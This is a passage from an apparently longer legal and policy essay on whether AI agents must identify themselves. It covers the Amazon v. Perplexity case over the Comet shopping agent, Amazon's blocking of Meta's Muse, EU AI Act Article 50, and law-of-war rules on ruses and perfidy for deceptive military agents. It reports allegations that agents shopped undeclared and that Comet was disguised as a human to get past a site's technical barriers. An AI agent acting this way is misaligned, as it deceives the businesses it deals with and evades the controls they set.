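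The draft requires the platform to deal with the agent "on the same terms as a user", which should forbid surcharges for people who shop through an agent. This requirement would be hard to enforce at a shop that already shows different prices to different customers, because there would be no single set of terms to compare with. The simplest fix would be to extend the ban on secondary use to the platform.

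### Amazon and an undeclared shopper

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's account, look at products and start a purchase. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon mainly accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and refusing to stop when asked. Amazon also alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers, according to an article on the legal website Mondaq.

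In its legal defence, Perplexity argued that Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers and that the company itself had not (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon may well have had that motive, but that doesn't settle whether the agent should have identified itself.

The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which forbids unauthorised access to computers. Amazon had a good precedent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company that entered Facebook accounts with passwords users had willingly given it. The court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access anyway, and that the company broke the law by continuing after a warning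 letter.

On March 9, 2026, a district judge relied on that ruling and barred Comet from customers' Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit paused the order eight days later and set it aside on August 4. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court reasoned that the act punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person. It concluded that the customer, using the tool on their own computer, accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who use an agent into criminals.

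Amazon petitioned the court on August 18 to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and should set the terms on which agents enter (MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The judges didn't decide whether a shopping agent has to identify itself as an agent. They limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in this act and on these facts, and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, pointed out that the ruling gives courts reason to examine how much the provider does behind the scenes. Past some undefined point, the provider becomes the one responsible for the visit.

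Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon pursued both openings in an amended complaint filed on September 21. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If those servers played a larger part in Comet's visits than the judges believed, the argument that only the customer accessed Amazon is weaker. The case is back in the district court, and Comet is allowed to shop at Amazon for now.

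Contract law shifts some of the risk to customers, because they accepted Amazon's terms. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue them, but Amazon can more easily block the agent. On the evening of September 20, it began blocking Muse, and customers using Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the terms they had agreed to.

Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, though Amazon had evidently recognised it anyway. Amazon also complained that Muse appeared to capture customers' login details, but Meta had already stated that Muse can't see passwords. About three weeks after the complaint, some of Muse's requests began to carry signatures, although Meta has not linked the two events. Muse runs on Meta's cloud servers, so Meta would find it harder than Perplexity did to argue that only the customer's own computer reached Amazon.

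A signature would address only one of Amazon's objections. Amazon's spokesperson argued that shopping apps should both operate openly and respect a shop's decision on whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. On that view, an agent identifies itself so that the shop can refuse it. Warner's bill pairs the duty to identify with a right of access, which gives providers a reason to comply, whereas a law that imposed only the duty would reward agents for hiding their identity.

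The bill might still not have settled this dispute. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it has agents enter a platform through a separate "door" and doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and act as the user. Comet is such an agent. If Perplexity could either register Comet for separate access or let it keep using the user's access undeclared, it would register only if separate access worked better.

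### Should an agent have to name its principal?

Amazon knew who Comet's customers were because they logged in. It is harder to decide whether an agent that arrives without an account should have to name the person it acts for. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents should have to identify themselves and their principals. *Private Again* disagrees, saying that anonymous agents protect buyers from discrimination.

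The best reason for naming principals is that software can't pay damages. If an agent orders 400 chairs and nobody collects them, the furniture maker needs a person or company to bill. Identifying that person or company doesn't determine how much they owe. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. Warner's bill doesn't allocate such losses among the customer, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider.

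The best argument against requiring agents to name the buyer is that a seller who knows who the buyer is can use that knowledge when negotiating the price, or refuse to deal. In *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017), Edelman, Luca and Svirsky sent Airbnb hosts requests that differed only in the guest's name. Hosts were about 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than guests with distinctively white ones. An agent that requested the room without giving the guest's name would have removed that cue.

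How identification affects prices depends on the buyers. Suppose a seller's chairs cost $150 each to make, and 100 buyers each send an agent to buy one. Some of the buyers would pay up to $300 and the rest up to $200. The seller has to set one price for everybody if the agents are anonymous, but can tell the groups apart and charge each its limit if the agents name the buyers they represent.

| Invented figures | 30 buyers would pay $300 | 40 buyers would pay $300 |
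|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit at a single price of $200 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Seller's profit at a single price of $300 | $4,500 | $6,000 |
| Price that anonymous buyers face | $200 | $300 |
| Anonymous buyers who get a chair | 100 | 40 |
| Identified buyers who get a chair | 100 | 100 |
| Extra that buyers pay for the same chairs if identified | $3,000 | $0 |

Anonymity saves the 30 keenest buyers $100 each in the first case, but in the second it prices out 60 people to whom the seller would have sold for less. It therefore protects some buyers at the expense of others, and a law that banned or guaranteed it everywhere would get one of these cases wrong. Discounts for students and pensioners work the same way, except that buyers choose whether to reveal their status. A buyer's agent could likewise prove student status without giving a name.

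Older law offers a compromise. Human agents have long been able to buy for an *undisclosed principal*, someone whose existence the seller doesn't know about. In the 1960s, Walt Disney's company bought thousands of acres near Orlando through companies that hid its name, so that landowners wouldn't raise their prices. American courts generally enforce such contracts, partly because the agent is personally bound, so the seller has someone to sue. But the seller can usually cancel if the agent falsely denied acting for anyone and knew that the seller would have refused to deal with the real buyer.

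An AI agent can't be personally bound by a contract, so its operator would have to be bound instead. A law could let an agent ask for prices anonymously if the operator guaranteed the order or the principal gave a name before the contract became binding. The seller would have to honour the quoted price after learning the name. That would protect Marlow Pumps while it collected quotes, and the furniture maker would still know whom to bill. It would not help a buyer whom the seller rejected at the last step, so discrimination law would still have to cover refusals.

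### The European duty to tell people

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires much less information and covers many more systems. Anyone who develops an AI system meant to deal directly with people must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. This part of the act has applied since August 2, 2026. A company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

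The act also requires this disclosure by a person's first interaction with the system at the latest, so a company can't wait until a sale is nearly made. The system doesn't have to name its operator or principal. A European seller's agent could keep the Honda owner's name and price floor secret, but a human buyer would have to be told that the agent was software.

The act exempts AI systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. A police chatbot could, for example, pose as a buyer of stolen goods. The exemption doesn't cover systems that the public uses to report crimes, so a chatbot taking a victim's report couldn't pose as an officer. Private security companies don't qualify merely because their work helps the police. Their phishing scanners seldom need the exemption, since a scanner that only loads web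 pages doesn't interact with anyone.

Article 50 doesn't require agents to identify themselves to other agents, because it protects only "natural persons". A buyer's agent and a shop's agent can therefore negotiate without either disclosing that it is software. If the shop's agent then hands the chat to an employee, the buyer's agent is talking to a person who hasn't been told that it is software. Whether the developer of the buyer's agent has broken the rule may depend on whether the agent was *intended* to interact with people, and the developer of a browsing agent could argue that it was built for websites.

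The limit to natural persons makes sense for a rule against fooling people, but it leaves out the serious mistakes agents make about one another, as in Anthropic's experiment with the three coding agents.

Article 2 excludes from the act any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs it. This exclusion is far broader than the American exception for military flights. A European army doesn't have to explain why a particular agent needs to hide what it is, and the act sets up no yearly review of how often agents do so.

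The word "exclusively" limits the AI Act's exclusion for military systems. If an army also used its planning agent to answer questions from civilian job applicants, Article 50 would apply to that use. The exclusion also doesn't give armies unlimited permission to deceive people with AI systems, because other laws still apply.

### Ruses and perfidy

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, permits *ruses of war*, which are acts that mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of armed conflict. The protocol's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

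The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*, which means leading an enemy to believe that the law of war protects someone, such as a civilian or a surrendering soldier, while intending to betray that belief. The standard case is a fighter who waves a white flag and then shoots the soldiers who come to accept the surrender. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but an older rule against treacherous killing or wounding also binds it.

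These rules normally allow a frigate to switch off AIS or a program to send no agent ID, because neither involves a claim about legal status. Soldiers, however, must distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack, usually by wearing a uniform. The *Tallinn Manual*, in which legal experts applied international law to cyber operations, found no matching duty to mark military websites or internet addresses. It warned that making them look civilian could still be perfidious if the purpose is to kill or injure.

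The law of naval warfare permits some false identities and forbids others. By long custom, a warship may fly a false flag as it approaches an enemy but must show its own before it attacks. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), an expert restatement of that law, includes this rule and also forbids warships from ever posing as hospital ships or as passenger ships carrying civilians. It is stricter with military aircraft, which may never pose as civilian.

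No law-of-war treaty mentions AIS, so lawyers have to extend the rules on flags to it. In wartime, a navy that broadcasts a false position for its own destroyer is probably using a lawful ruse. If the destroyer broadcasts the identity of a cargo ship, it should at least stop the false broadcast before it fires. Broadcasting the identity of a hospital ship would be unlawful from the start.

The same reasoning gives likely answers for AI agents in an armed conflict:

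| What the agent does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Explores an enemy network and sends no ID | Lawful, since silence claims no protection |
| Reports a convoy in the wrong place | Permitted ruse |
| Poses as the enemy's own supply agent to copy its orders | Usually a permitted ruse or espionage |
| Poses as a hospital's agent to get an "ambulance" through a checkpoint, from which soldiers then open fire | Perfidy |
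| Poses as a hospital's agent and only copies files | Not perfidy, because nobody is killed, injured or captured, though misuse of the Red Cross emblem would break another rule |

These rules protect third parties. If soldiers learn that ambulances carry gunmen, they start to fire at ambulances, including ones that may be carrying patients. Lies about a convoy's position don't cause this harm, since an enemy already has reason to doubt them.

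The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to extend the protection to computers through a *digital emblem*, a marker that hospitals and aid organisations could attach to their systems. Unlike most military signals, it would have to be readable by the enemy. Attackers would also need to be able to check for it without revealing that an attack was coming, or few would check. The drawback, as with ADS-B, is that criminals could read it too, and could use it to find hospitals to extort.

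### Identities inside government networks

In August 2026 the technology chief of the US intelligence agencies called for verifiable identities for AI agents in government. This is compatible with the agencies' unusual need for secrecy, because an agent's identity can stay on internal systems. It needs to be readable by the system that decides whether an agent may open a database, the staff who watch the network, and an inspector who later reads the logs, but not by foreign governments or ordinary websites.

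IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. The bill seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and company networks. A network's owner can insist on identification more easily than a public website can, because the owner decides which programs run there and can cut off any that don't comply.

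Even inside government, not every system that an agent contacts needs its full identity. For example, an analyst's agent might query another agency's database about a foreign official. The database has to verify that the agent has the right clearance and a permitted purpose. If it also records the analyst's name, anyone who steals its logs can see which analyst is interested in whom. The analyst's own agency could keep the name and give the database a pseudonym, which an inspector could trace to the analyst if abuse is suspected.

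Identification becomes a problem when the same agent leaves the network to read public web pages, because its government identity would reveal to a page's owner that an intelligence agency is interested. The agency can remove the identity at the network's edge and keep its own record of the visit, so that outsiders can't identify the agent but the agency can still hold it accountable. Posing as a particular journalist or aid worker would be worse than removing the identity, even in peacetime, when the rules on perfidy don't apply, because real journalists and aid workers would then come under suspicion.
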